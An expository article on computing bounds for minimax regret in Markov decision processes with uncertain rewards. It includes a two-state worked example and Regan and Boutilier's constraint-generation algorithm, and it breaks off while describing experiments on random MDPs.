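# Computing upper and lower bounds on minimax regret when rewards are uncertain

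## Regret, uncertain rewards and what a bound certifies

Minimax regret is a criterion for making a decision when some of the facts are unknown. The decision maker works out how far each option could fall short of the one that would have been best in hindsight, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951 because Abraham Wald's rule of guarding against the worst outcome seemed conservative.

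Minimax regret can be used for planning when rewards are uncertain. A planner must choose a policy, which is a rule for acting over many steps. She knows how the world responds to each action, but only roughly how much each outcome is worth. Minimax regret gives her a policy that no other policy would have beaten by more than a stated amount, whatever the true rewards are. Computing the smallest such amount exactly is NP-hard. No known algorithm handles every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. People therefore usually compute upper and lower bounds on the amount instead.

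### Policies as vectors, rewards as a set

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that this action leads to state $s'$, a distribution $\alpha$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

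There is a second way to write a policy, and nearly everything below depends on it. Let $f(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers are the policy's occupancy frequencies (some authors call them visitation frequencies). A non-negative list of numbers is a valid set of occupancy frequencies exactly when the flow into each state matches the flow out:

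$$\sum_a f(s,a) = \alpha(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, f(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Dividing $f(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers the policy. Written with these frequencies, the value of a policy is a dot product, $r \cdot f$, and the set $F$ of valid frequencies has flat sides because only linear equations and inequalities define it. Finding the best policy for a known reward function then means maximising $r \cdot f$ over $F$, which is a linear program that computers can solve quickly.

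Rewards are hard to know because they encode what somebody wants, whereas one can estimate transition probabilities by watching the system run. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people find it very hard to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences, and that an MDP needs such a number for every state and action. People may also confuse the value of a state in itself with the value of the better states it can lead to. In other settings, the difficulty is computational. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, give the example of autonomic computing, where finding a single reward value can take a demanding calculation of what extra resources would be worth.

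The planner usually has constraints on the rewards. These can come from an expert who gives a range for some reward, a user's answer to a question, or someone's past behaviour, which rules out certain preferences. Each constraint is typically a linear inequality on $r$, and together they define the reward set $\mathcal{R} = \{r : Cr \le d\}$, a polytope that most of this literature assumes to be bounded.

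Regan and Boutilier build up the criterion in stages. The regret of a policy $f$ under a reward function $r$ is what the planner loses by not having used the best policy for $r$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(f,r) = \max_{g \in F} \; r\cdot g - r \cdot f.$$

The maximum regret of $f$ is the largest regret that any reward function in the set produces:

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathrm{Reg}(f,r) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \max_{g \in F} \; r\cdot(g-f).$$

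And minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret on offer:

$$\mathrm{MMR} = \min_{f \in F} \mathrm{MR}(f).$$

This can be read as a game in which the planner commits to $f$, and an imagined adversary then picks a reward function $r$ and a comparison policy $g$ to maximise the planner's regret. Since $F$ includes randomised policies, the planner may mix her actions, and the adversary sees the mixing probabilities but not which actions are drawn. If $\mathrm{MR}(f) = \delta$, then no policy beats $f$ by more than $\delta$ in expected value, even one designed with full knowledge of the true rewards.

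### A two-state example

The following problem is small enough to check by hand. In state 1, the action "safe" gives a reward of 0.4 and ends the episode, while "go" gives no reward and leads to state 2. In state 2, "left" gives a reward of $x$ and "right" gives $y$, and the episode ends either way. There is no discounting. Only $x$ and $y$ are unknown to the planner.

We can describe a policy here by three probabilities that add up to 1: $p_{\text{safe}}$, the probability of playing safe, and $p_{\text{left}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$, the probabilities of going and then turning left or right. Its value is $0.4\,p_{\text{safe}} + x\,p_{\text{left}} + y\,p_{\text{right}}$.

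The rewards $x$ and $y$ can come from one of three sets. In the box, each can be anything in $[0,1]$. The band is the part of the box where $x$ and $y$ differ by at most 0.5. In the equal set, $x = y$. The box is an example of rectangular uncertainty, where each reward varies independently of the others. In the band and the equal set, the rewards are coupled, so learning about $x$ can narrow the possible values of $y$.

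| Policy | Worst-case value | Maximum regret, box | Maximum regret, band | Maximum regret, equal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Go, then left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Go, then toss a fair coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The row for "safe" is the same throughout because the adversary needs only one good alternative. She sets $x = 1$ (and $y = 1$ too, if the set requires it), so the planner collects 0.4 when 1 was available, a regret of 0.6.

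The regret of "go, then left" depends heavily on the coupling between $x$ and $y$. On the box, the adversary sets $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so the regret is 1. On the band, $y$ can exceed $x$ by at most 0.5, so the regret is 0.5. On the equal set, left and right give the same reward, and the adversary's best reply is $x = y = 0$. The regret is then 0.4, because "safe" would have earned 0.4.

The coin toss is a hedge, so on the box the planner now collects half the reward on average even if the adversary sets one reward to 1 and the other to 0. On the band, wrong turns lose the planner at most 0.25 on average, so the adversary again does better with $x = y = 0$. No policy beats the coin toss on the box, but on the other two sets the planner can improve on it by playing safe part of the time. The exact minimax regret is 0.5 on the box, 0.32 on the band and 0.24 on the equal set.

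### Maximin, and whether regret is too optimistic

The older alternative to regret is maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value:

$$\max_{f \in F} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; r \cdot f.$$

In the example, the maximin policy always plays "safe", because all three reward sets contain the point $x = y = 0$, where a policy's value is just $0.4\,p_{\text{safe}}$. This policy guarantees a value of 0.4 but has a maximum regret of 0.6.

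That policy is sensible if falling below 0.4 would be a disaster. Otherwise it looks too cautious, because a single bad reward function has determined the choice, and all the reward functions under which going is the better choice have been ignored. Regan and Boutilier argue for regret on these grounds. A policy is penalised under a reward function only if some other policy would have done better under that same function, so a reward function under which every policy does equally badly adds no regret.

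Maximin has a computational advantage. The formula involves no comparison policy, so for a fixed policy the adversary only has to minimise $r \cdot f$ over a polytope, which is a linear program. The planner's whole problem can then be solved by linear programming as well.

Kurtz and van Parys object that regret can be too optimistic. Someone who minimises it cares about missed gains in good scenarios as much as about losses in bad ones, and may give up protection against the losses to pursue the gains. In their example, a company has to place a service hub using a forecast of where its customers will be, which may be wrong by some amount. Each customer's frustration grows with the square of the distance to the hub, and the average frustration equals the variance of the customers' locations plus the squared distance from the hub to their mean location. No placement changes the variance, so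 it cancels out of the regret, and the regret-minimising hub is at the centre of the region where the mean might lie. This choice ignores the variance, although variance is a large part of what makes a bad scenario bad. In the instance they construct, this hub has a higher worst-case average frustration than the hub of a company that simply trusts its forecast, for every size of forecasting error.

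That is a real failure, and it is an odd one for a method that people adopt in order to be careful. But there is a limit to how bad it can get, and the inequality that sets the limit is in the same paper. In terms of rewards it goes like this. Let $m$ be the maximin policy and $V$ its worst-case value. For any $r$ in the set, $f$ falls short of the best policy by at most $\mathrm{MR}(f)$, and so it falls short of $m$ by at most that much too:

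$$r\cdot f \;\ge\; r \cdot m - \mathrm{MR}(f) \;\ge\; V - \mathrm{MR}(f).$$

So maximum regret is also an upper bound on how much worst-case value a planner gives up. In the example, the coin toss on the box has a worst-case value of 0, which is 0.4 less than "safe" guarantees. This loss is within the coin toss's maximum regret of 0.5.

Whether this answers the objection depends on the size of the maximum regret. If it is 0.02 on a scale where rewards run up to 1, the objection hardly matters. If it is 0.5, the objection stands, and the planner should check the worst-case value separately, which takes little computation. The cap also assumes that the true reward function is in the set. That is doubtful for predictions from machine-learning models without reliable error bounds, which are Kurtz and van Parys's main concern. However, their hub example also shows an advantage of regret. If customers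 might be arbitrarily far away, the worst-case cost of every hub is infinite, so maximin cannot choose between hubs, while maximum regret stays finite.

An older complaint is that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose the two-state example had no action "right" and $x$ ranged over $[0,1]$. "Go, then left" would have a maximum regret of 0.4 (when $x = 0$) and "safe" would have 0.6 (when $x = 1$), so going left would be better. When "right" is restored, with the box as the reward set, the maximum regret of going left rises to 1 while that of "safe" stays at 0.6, so "safe" is better.

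Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, acknowledge this, and note that Savage himself could not give the criterion a "categorical" defence. They also address the Bayesian objection that regret is too cautious and that one should instead put a probability distribution over the possible utility functions and maximise expected value. Their answer is mostly practical. Good priors over what a wide class of users want are hard to obtain, whereas bounds are easy to obtain and compute with. Maximum regret is also an upper bound on expected loss under any prior, since an average cannot exceed a maximum. They add that some procurement clients dislike probabilistic assurances because they do not want to leave money on the table, even at low odds, and want a guarantee about how much they could be leaving.

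The case for minimax regret is that it gives a guarantee in units of reward, which a planner can inspect and then accept or reject. This does not make it the only rational criterion, and the irrelevant-alternatives problem remains.

### Why the calculation is hard

For a fixed policy $f$, the adversary chooses a reward function $r$ and a policy $g$ to maximise $r \cdot (g - f)$. Finding the best $g$ for a known $r$ is a linear program, and so is finding the best $r$ for a known $g$, since the objective is then linear over the reward set. Choosing both together is harder because the objective contains the product $r \cdot g$ of two unknowns, which is neither convex nor concave. Regan and Boutilier describe the resulting problem as a non-convex quadratic program.

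In the example, if the planner plays safe and the reward set is the box, the adversary can get a regret of 0.6 by setting $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and comparing with going left, or by setting $x = 0$, $y = 1$ and comparing with going right. The midpoint of those two choices has $x = y = 0.5$ and a comparison policy that goes left or right on a coin toss, and its regret is only 0.1. Regret therefore has two peaks with lower values between them, so an adversary who starts in the wrong place and only moves uphill can end up on the lower peak when their heights differ.

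The adversary can confine her search to the corners of $\mathcal{R}$, since some corner together with some deterministic policy always attains the maximum. But a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, and there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies. Working backwards through time one step at a time, the usual method for MDPs, doesn't help either. Regan and Boutilier note that this would let the adversary choose new rewards at every stage, which gives her too much power, because a state must give the same reward each time the planner visits it.

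Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that computing the minimax-regret strategy of an MDP whose reward parameters are unknown in advance is NP-hard. This result applies directly to the problem defined above. NP-hardness concerns the whole class of problems, and many individual cases are easy. Xu and Mannor propose algorithms that are efficient "under favorable conditions", and Regan and Boutilier identify one such condition: if only polynomially many policies are optimal for some reward function in the set, minimax regret can be computed in polynomial time.

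Results on neighbouring problems mostly do not cover minimax regret for reward-uncertain MDPs. Operations researchers study min-max regret (the same criterion, usually with costs in place of rewards) for many kinds of optimisation problem, often under interval uncertainty, where each coefficient varies independently within its own range. Averbakh and Lebedev showed in 2005 that min-max regret for linear programs with interval objective coefficients is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers in the input are small. A reward-uncertain MDP on a box is a special case of such a linear program, and a special case of a hard problem is not necessarily hard, so the theorem of Xu and Mannor is still needed. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) describes most of the algorithms for the linear-programming problem as either conservative or computationally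 demanding, and the same trade-off applies to the methods for MDPs.

The planner can compute minimax regret in polynomial time if she knows that the true reward function is one of a finite list $r_1, \dots, r_k$. She first solves $k$ ordinary MDPs to get the best achievable value $V^*(r_i)$ for each. She then solves a linear program that minimises $\delta$ over $f \in F$ subject to $V^*(r_i) - r_i \cdot f \le \delta$ for every $i$. The same method would work for a polytope, even though it contains infinitely many reward functions, because its corners would be enough, but there are too many corners to list.

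Randomisation can also make minimax regret much easier to compute. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) studies problems of selecting a subset of items, such as the edges of a shortest path. If the decision maker must commit to a single subset, the min-max regret versions of most such problems are NP-hard, even when the original problem is easy. The paper shows that if she may randomise, the regret version of every polynomially solvable problem of this type is also polynomially solvable, whether the uncertain values are given as intervals or as a finite list of scenarios.

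Averbakh and Lebedev proved the interval case hard for linear programs, where mixing is already allowed. Selection problems with mixing are easier because the adversary's choice of $g$ determines her choice of $r$. Each term of the regret has the form $r_i(g_i - f_i)$, where the adversary's comparison $g_i$ is either 0 or 1 and the decision maker's $f_i$ is a probability. If $g_i = 1$, the bracket cannot be negative, so the adversary sets $r_i to the top of its range. If $g_i = 0$, the bracket cannot be positive, so she sets $r_i$ to the bottom. Her problem, which involved a product of two unknowns, then becomes an ordinary problem in $g$ alone. In a general MDP, occupancy frequencies are fractions that depend on chance and discounting. There $g_i$ may be above or below $f_i$, so $g$ alone no longer determines $r$ and this reduction fails.

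The two-state example is a selection problem because it has no chance transitions, no discounting and no way back to an earlier state. It therefore belongs to the easy class when the uncertainty set is a box, and it is not evidence of how hard large MDPs are. For general convex uncertainty sets, however, Mastin and colleagues proved that even computing the maximum regret of one fixed solution is NP-hard.

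In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) look for deterministic policies that ignore history, given a finite list of MDPs that may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards. They prove that finding the best single policy is NP-hard by turning any instance of the logic problem 3-SAT into a list of MDPs that has a zero-regret policy exactly when the instance has a solution. This is consistent with the linear program for finite lists, which needs shared transitions and allows randomised policies.

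In *Linear Objective Problems*, Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026) study interval min-max regret for problems that are hard even when every cost is known, including knapsack, the travelling salesman problem and vertex cover. They prove that the regret version of every problem in a broad class, which they call LOP-complete, is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a complexity class above NP that contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, …?". Under standard assumptions, this rules out any integer program of reasonable size for these regret problems. An MDP with known rewards is easy to solve, so their theorem does not apply to minimax regret in MDPs.

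### What each calculation certifies

Given all this, a planner with a large problem will usually have to settle for bounds, and it is surprisingly easy to misread what a bound says. Let $L$ be any list of adversary choices, each one a reward function from the set paired with a comparison policy. Then for every policy $f$,

$$\min_{f' \in F} \; \max_{(g,r) \in L} \; r \cdot (g - f') \;\;\le\;\; \mathrm{MMR} \;\;\le\;\; \mathrm{MR}(f).$$

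The right-hand inequality holds because minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret over all policies, and $f$ is one of them. So an upper bound on any policy's maximum regret is also an upper bound on minimax regret, even if the planner guessed the policy. In the example, "safe" gives an upper bound of 0.6 on all three sets, and the coin toss lowers it to 0.5 on the box and 0.4 on the other two.

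The left-hand inequality holds because restricting the adversary to a short list of reward functions cannot increase the planner's minimax regret, so the value of the restricted game is a lower bound. For example, the list could contain only $x = y = 0$, where regret is measured against "safe", and $x = y = 1$, where it is measured against "go". A policy that plays safe with probability $p_{\text{safe}}$ has regret $0.4(1 - p_{\text{safe}})$ under the first and $0.6\,p_{\text{safe}}$ under the second. The planner minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, at $p_{\text{safe}} = 0.4$, which gives a regret of 0.24. Both reward functions belong to all three sets, so 0.24 is a lower bound on minimax regret for each set, and for the equal set it is the exact value.

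By a standard fact about linear programs, some list of at most $|S||A| + 1$ adversary choices always gives the exact minimax regret, although finding that list may be hard. Given the list, one can prove in polynomial time that minimax regret is at least a given number. The reward-uncertain MDP with randomised policies is therefore easier, in the worst case, than the regret problems that Grüne and colleagues study, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

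The two bounds are most useful together. If the planner knows that $\mathrm{MR}(f) \le U$ and that minimax regret is at least $\ell$, then her policy's maximum regret is within $U - \ell$ of the best that any policy can achieve. She can then decide whether closing the gap is worth more computing time.

The regret of $f$ under any reward function in the set is a lower bound on the maximum regret of $f$. Such bounds are easy to compute, but they should not be mistaken for lower bounds on minimax regret. For example, "go, then left" has a maximum regret of at least 1 on the box, because $x = 0$, $y = 1$ is possible, yet minimax regret there is 0.5. The bound of 1 shows that going left is a bad policy, and a planner may discard the policy on that basis. To get a lower bound on minimax regret, she would have to show that every policy has at least the claimed regret under some adversary choice.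 The restricted game shows this only if the planner's side of the game, the minimum over $f'$, is solved to optimality or has a valid lower bound of its own.

Enlarging the reward set cannot lower maximum regret or minimax regret, so a planner who finds the band awkward can replace it with the box and still get a valid, though looser, upper bound. For the coin toss, the box gives 0.5 and the band gives 0.4. Lutz and colleagues use the same property to get lower bounds in their own setting. Adding MDPs to a list cannot reduce minimax regret, so the minimax regret for part of the list is a lower bound for the whole list. Restricting the planner's choice of policies also cannot lower minimax regret. If she considers only deterministic policies, the best she can do on the box is 0.6, with "safe", which is an upper bound on the 0.5 she can achieve by randomising.

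An approximate adversary has the opposite effect, because it can underestimate a policy's maximum regret. Suppose a program evaluates the coin toss on the box with a heuristic search that tries only $x = y = 0$ and finds a regret of 0.4. If this is taken as the policy's maximum regret, and hence as an upper bound on minimax regret, the bound is invalid because the true minimax regret is 0.5.

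## Exact minimax regret by constraint generation

The minimax regret against a short list of adversary choices is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, and the exact maximum regret of any policy is an upper bound. In 2009 Regan and Boutilier combined these bounds in an exact algorithm for MDPs with uncertain rewards. The algorithm finds the best policy against the current list, finds the adversary's best reply to that policy, adds the reply to the list and repeats. When the two bounds meet, the planner has the exact minimax regret and a policy that achieves it.

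### A linear program with too many constraints

On paper, the linear program for a finite list of reward functions extends to the whole reward set. It makes $\delta$ as small as possible while no adversary choice produces a regret above it:

$$\min_{f \in F,\;\delta} \; \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad r\cdot g - r\cdot f \le \delta \quad \text{for every } g \in F \text{ and } r \in \mathcal{R}.$$

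In each constraint, $r$ and $g$ are known, so the constraint is linear in the unknowns $f$ and $\delta$. The problem differs from an ordinary linear program only in having infinitely many constraints, one for each pair of policy and reward function.

Almost all of the constraints are redundant. It is enough to keep one for each corner of the reward set, using the policy that is best at that corner, but that is still too many to write down. An MDP with ten states and five actions has 50 rewards, and if each has its own interval, the reward set is a box with $2^{50}$ corners, more than a thousand trillion.

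Constraint generation is a bet that only a few of these corners matter. The master problem is the same program with a list of $k$ adversary choices in place of all of them:

$$\min_{f \in F,\;\delta} \; \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_i\cdot g_i - r_i\cdot f \le \delta \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k.$$

This is the linear program for an MDP with one extra variable and $k$ extra constraints, and Regan and Boutilier found that it can be solved very quickly. The list can start empty, in which case any policy can be the first candidate.

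### Finding the adversary's best reply

The subproblem takes the master's policy $f$ and computes its true maximum regret when the adversary can choose any reward function in the set. This is the hard part because the objective contains the product $r \cdot g$ of two unknowns, the reward function and the adversary's occupancy frequencies. Regan and Boutilier avoid this product by representing the adversary's policy with binary variables instead of occupancy frequencies.

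Let $V(s)$ be the value of acting optimally from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally after that. Let $I(s,a)$ be 1 if the adversary's comparison policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The subproblem is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{r,\,V,\,Q,\,I} \quad & \sum_s \alpha(s)\,V(s) - r\cdot f \\
\text{subject to} \quad & Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \\
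& V(s) \ge Q(s,a) \\
& V(s) \le Q(s,a) + \bigl(1 - I(s,a)\bigr)\,M(s,a) \\
& \sum_a I(s,a) = 1, \qquad I(s,a) \in \{0,1\} \\
& C r \le d,
\end{aligned}$$

where the constraints hold for every state and action. This is a mixed-integer program, meaning that everything in it is linear but some variables must be whole numbers.

The objective is the comparison policy's value minus the planner's value, both under the same $r$. Because $f$ is fixed, $r \cdot f$ is linear. The first constraint is the usual definition of $Q$. The second makes $V(s)$ at least as large as the value of every action. The third bounds $V(s)$ from above, which is necessary because the adversary makes $V$ as large as possible. For the action with $I(s,a) = 1$, the last term vanishes and $V(s)$ cannot exceed $Q(s,a)$. Together with the second constraint, this forces $V(s)$ to equal the value of the chosen action, which must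 then be a best one. For the other actions, $I(s,a) = 0$, and the big-M constant $M(s,a)$ must be large enough that the third constraint has no effect.

The constants are differences between two value functions:

$$M(s,a) = V^{\top}(s) - Q^{\bot}(s,a).$$

Here $V^{\top}$ is the optimal value function when every reward is as high as it can be, and $Q^{\bot}$ gives the action values of the optimal policy when every reward is as low as it can be. Neither reward function needs to belong to the reward set. No feasible reward function can make $V(s)$ larger than $V^{\top}(s)$ or $Q(s,a)$ smaller than $Q^{\bot}(s,a)$, so $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ cannot exceed $M(s,a)$.

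In the two-state example on the box, the highest rewards are $x = y = 1$ and the lowest are $x = y = 0$. The best possible value in state 1 is 1 and "safe" is always worth 0.4, so the constant for "safe" is 0.6. The other three constants are 1. Suppose the planner plays "safe" and the adversary switches on "go" and "left". The constraint for "safe" then caps $V$ in state 1 at $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$, and the adversary reaches that cap with $x = 1$, for a regret of 0.6. If the constant for "safe" were 0.3 instead, the cap would be 0.7, and the program would exclude every reward function with $x$ or $y$ above 0.7. It would then return a regret of 0.3, which is half the policy's true maximum regret and therefore not a valid upper bound.

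Constants that are too large don't change the exact answer, but they make the problem harder to solve. Solvers for mixed-integer programs first let the switches take fractional values and then rule fractions out case by case, and a large constant allows more fractional solutions. The formula for $M(s,a)$ treats every reward separately, so it does not account for coupling. On the equal set, left and right always have the same value, yet the constants for both are still 1. A high discount factor can also make the constants larger. At 0.95, which Regan and Boutilier use in their experiments, a reward that recurs at every step is worth 20 times its size, and the constants can grow in proportion.

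The solution to the subproblem contains a reward function $r_i$ and its optimal values $V_i$, but not the occupancy frequencies $g_i$ of the comparison policy. The master problem uses $g_i$ only in the product $r_i \cdot g_i$, which equals $\sum_s \alpha(s) V_i(s)$.

### Why the two numbers enclose the answer

The master value is a lower bound on minimax regret because the adversary can choose only from the list. It never decreases, since each round adds a constraint and removes none.

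The subproblem's value is an upper bound because it is the exact maximum regret of one policy, but it can go up as well as down between iterations. The master problem accounts only for the adversary's choices on the current list, so its policy can do very badly once the adversary can choose freely. The planner should therefore keep the policy with the smallest maximum regret found so far and use that regret as her upper bound.

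Regan and Boutilier's stopping test compares the maximum regret of $f$ with the master value from the same round. If they are equal, $f$ satisfies every constraint in the full program, including those not yet generated, and is optimal. If the maximum regret is larger, the adversary's reply gives the constraint that $f$ violates most, and this constraint joins the master problem. The process must end if the solver returns corner solutions, because there are finitely many of them and no reply can repeat before the end. If one did, $f$ would already satisfy its constraint, and the two values would be equal.

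A planner can stop before this, because the gap between the best upper bound so far and the master value limits how far her policy is from optimal. Boutilier and colleagues, who used the same two bounds for one-shot decisions, point out that if time runs out just after the master problem is solved, the newest policy has no upper bound yet, and getting one takes another run of the subproblem.

If the mixed-integer solver runs out of time on the subproblem, it returns the regret of the best adversary reply it has found and a proven upper limit on the regret of any reply. Only the proven limit is a valid upper bound on the policy's maximum regret. The best reply found can still be added to the master problem's list, because it is a legitimate adversary choice.

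### The two-state example, worked through

On the box, starting from "safe", the run takes three rounds.

| Policy | Master value (lower bound) | Maximum regret of this policy | Best upper bound | Reply added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none yet | 0.6 | 0.6 | $x=1$, $y=0$, go left |
| Go, then left | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | $x=0$, $y=1$, go right |
| Go, then toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none needed |

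After the first round, the list contains only a reward function under which going left is best. The planner can avoid all regret against that list by going left, so the master value is 0. The adversary then chooses a reward function under which going right is best, which gives going left a regret of 1. This exceeds the maximum regret of "safe", so the upper bound stays at 0.6. With both reward functions on the list, a policy's two regrets are $1 - 0.4\,p_{\text{safe}} - p_{\text{left}}$ and $1 - 0.4\,p_{\text{safe}} - p_{\text{right}}$. For any fixed $p_{\text{safe}}$, the larger regret is smallest when $p_{\text{left}} = p_{\text{right}}$, which makes both regrets $0.5 + 0.1\,p_{\text{safe}}$. The planner therefore never plays safe and goes left or right with equal probability. The subproblem finds no regret above 0.5 for this policy, so the run ends after using two of the box's four corners.

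The run avoided an extra round partly by luck. When the planner plays safe, every reward function with $x = 1$ gives a regret of 0.6, whatever $y$ is. If the solver had returned $x = y = 1$, the new constraint would have penalized playing safe without favoring either turn, and the run would have needed another round.

On the band, the lower and upper bounds both improve gradually, so this example shows more clearly what a planner gains by stopping early. The band has six corners: $(0,0)$, $(0.5,0)$, $(0,0.5)$, $(1,0.5)$, $(0.5,1)$ and $(1,1)$. When several replies tie, the run below uses one of them.

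| Policy | Master value (lower bound) | Maximum regret of this policy | Best upper bound | Reply added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none yet | 0.6 | 0.6 | $x=1$, $y=0.5$, go left |
| Go, then left | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $x=0.5$, $y=1$, go right |
| Go, then toss a fair coin | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $x=y=0$, play safe |
| Safe 0.2, left 0.4, right 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | none needed |

A planner who stopped after the third round would have the coin toss, which has a maximum regret of 0.4, and a guarantee that no policy has a maximum regret below 0.25. She would know that the coin toss's maximum regret is at most 0.15 above the best policy's, though the actual difference is 0.08.

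We can confirm the final answer by checking the corners by hand. The last policy has value $0.08 + 0.4x + 0.4y$. Its regret is 0.32 at $(0,0)$, where "safe" would have earned 0.4, and also 0.32 at $(1,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$, where the right turn would have earned 1. Its regret is 0.22 at $(0.5,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$, and 0.12 at $(1,1)$, so its maximum regret is 0.32.

We can show that no policy does better by letting the adversary draw her reply at random, choosing $(0,0)$ with probability 7/15 and each of $(1,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$ with probability 4/15. "Safe" then has an expected regret of $\tfrac{8}{15} \times 0.6 = 0.32$. Going left has $\tfrac{7}{15} \times 0.4 + \tfrac{4}{15} \times 0.5 = 0.32$, and going right has the same by symmetry, so every mixture of the three also has 0.32. Since an average cannot exceed a maximum, every policy has a maximum regret of at least 0.32. Solving the master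 problem, a linear program, also produces these probabilities as weights on its constraints. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) uses the same principle, which it credits to Chassein and Goerigk. For any random mix of scenarios, the expected regret of the best response is a lower bound on the minimax regret, and the paper studies the mix that makes this bound as high as possible.

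On the equal set, where the exact value is 0.24, an optimal policy chooses safe with probability 0.4 and left and right with probability 0.3 each. Any other split of the remaining 0.6 between left and right is equally good, because they always give the same reward.

All three answers depend on randomisation. With the best deterministic policy, maximum regret rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on the box, from 0.32 to 0.5 on the band, and from 0.24 to 0.4 on the equal set. For one-shot selection problems with interval uncertainty, Mastin and colleagues found that the deterministic problem is an integer program and the randomised problem corresponds to its linear relaxation, which drops the whole-number requirement. The two-state example on the box is a problem of this type, with an integer optimum of 0.6 and a relaxed optimum of 0.5.

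### Origins in one-shot decisions

The algorithm is a form of Benders' decomposition, a 1962 technique for splitting a large optimisation problem into a master problem and a subproblem. Researchers had already applied it to regret in one-shot decisions, such as recommending a single product or plan. In this setting, Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* compares procedures for questioning a user whose utilities are only partly known, and the 2006 paper by Boutilier, Patrascu and others describes the full loop between the master problem and subproblem.

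The 2006 paper deals with choices such as renting a car or buying a house. Each option is a combination of features, and its utility is a sum of terms that each involve only a few features. Any combination could be the one the adversary compares against, so the number of possible constraints is enormous, but the algorithm needed very few. The house problem had 47,775,744 combinations, and the algorithm found the exact minimax regret with 7 constraints in 0.48 seconds. The car problem had almost 62 billion combinations and took 63 constraints and 15 seconds. Boutilier and colleagues attribute these small numbers largely to the structure of the utility functions.

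In a further run on the car problem, with narrower utility ranges, the algorithm generated the first ten constraints in 1.7 seconds and the first thirty in 8.9, and finished after 57 constraints and 24.62 seconds. The lower bound rose steeply at first because early constraints raise it the most and because the master problem is quicker to solve when it has few constraints. On random problems, both the running time and the number of constraints grew exponentially with the number of features, but the algorithm still needed only a tiny fraction of the possible constraints. With 30 features, it needed 47 on average, out of a possible $2.8 \times 10^{16}$.

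These problems also have a product of two unknowns when linear constraints tie the utilities together. The adversary chooses both a utility $u$ and a binary variable $I$ indicating whether her option has the corresponding combination of features, and her gain contains $uI$. Because $I$ is binary, Boutilier and colleagues can replace the product with a new variable $Y$ that satisfies $Y \le u$ and $Y \le I\,u^{\uparrow}$, where $u^{\uparrow}$ is an upper limit on $u$ that acts as a big-M constant. If $I = 0$, the second constraint holds $Y$ down to 0. If $I = 1$, the adversary sets $Y = u$ to maximize her gain.

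*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2004) uses the same approach to design the rules of auctions and settlements when the designer knows only a set of possible preferences for each participant. In one example, an arbitrator must decide who gets a painting in a divorce, and each spouse may be strongly or weakly attached to it. The spouses will report their feelings truthfully only if the rules give them no reason to lie. The master problem chooses a set of rules, and the subproblem finds the preferences and alternative rules for which the arbitrator's regret would be greatest. Without payments between the spouses, the best rules have a maximum regret of 27.7, on a scale where the painting is worth 100 to a strongly attached spouse. These rules include some probability of burning the painting, an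 outcome both spouses hate, because the threat discourages them from exaggerating their attachment.

This substitution does not carry over directly to MDPs. The adversary's gain contains a reward times an occupancy frequency, and occupancy frequencies are usually fractions even when the policy is deterministic, so neither factor is a binary variable. Regan and Boutilier therefore had to introduce value functions and attach binary variables to actions. The master problem is easier for MDPs because the planner may randomise, which makes it a linear program. In the 2006 paper it is an integer program, because a one-shot recommendation is a choice among separate items.

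McMahan, Gordon and Blum had used a related algorithm in 2003 to find maximin policies for MDPs with uncertain rewards, combining linear programming with constraint generation. The maximin subproblem is an ordinary linear program, and in Regan and Boutilier's comparison, computing maximin took far less time than computing minimax regret.

### Speed on random MDPs

Regan and Boutilier tested the method on randomly generated MDPs. Each action could lead to only about $\log n$ of the $n$ states, every state was equally likely to be the starting state, and the discount factor was 0.95. Every reward had its own randomly drawn interval, so the reward sets were boxes.

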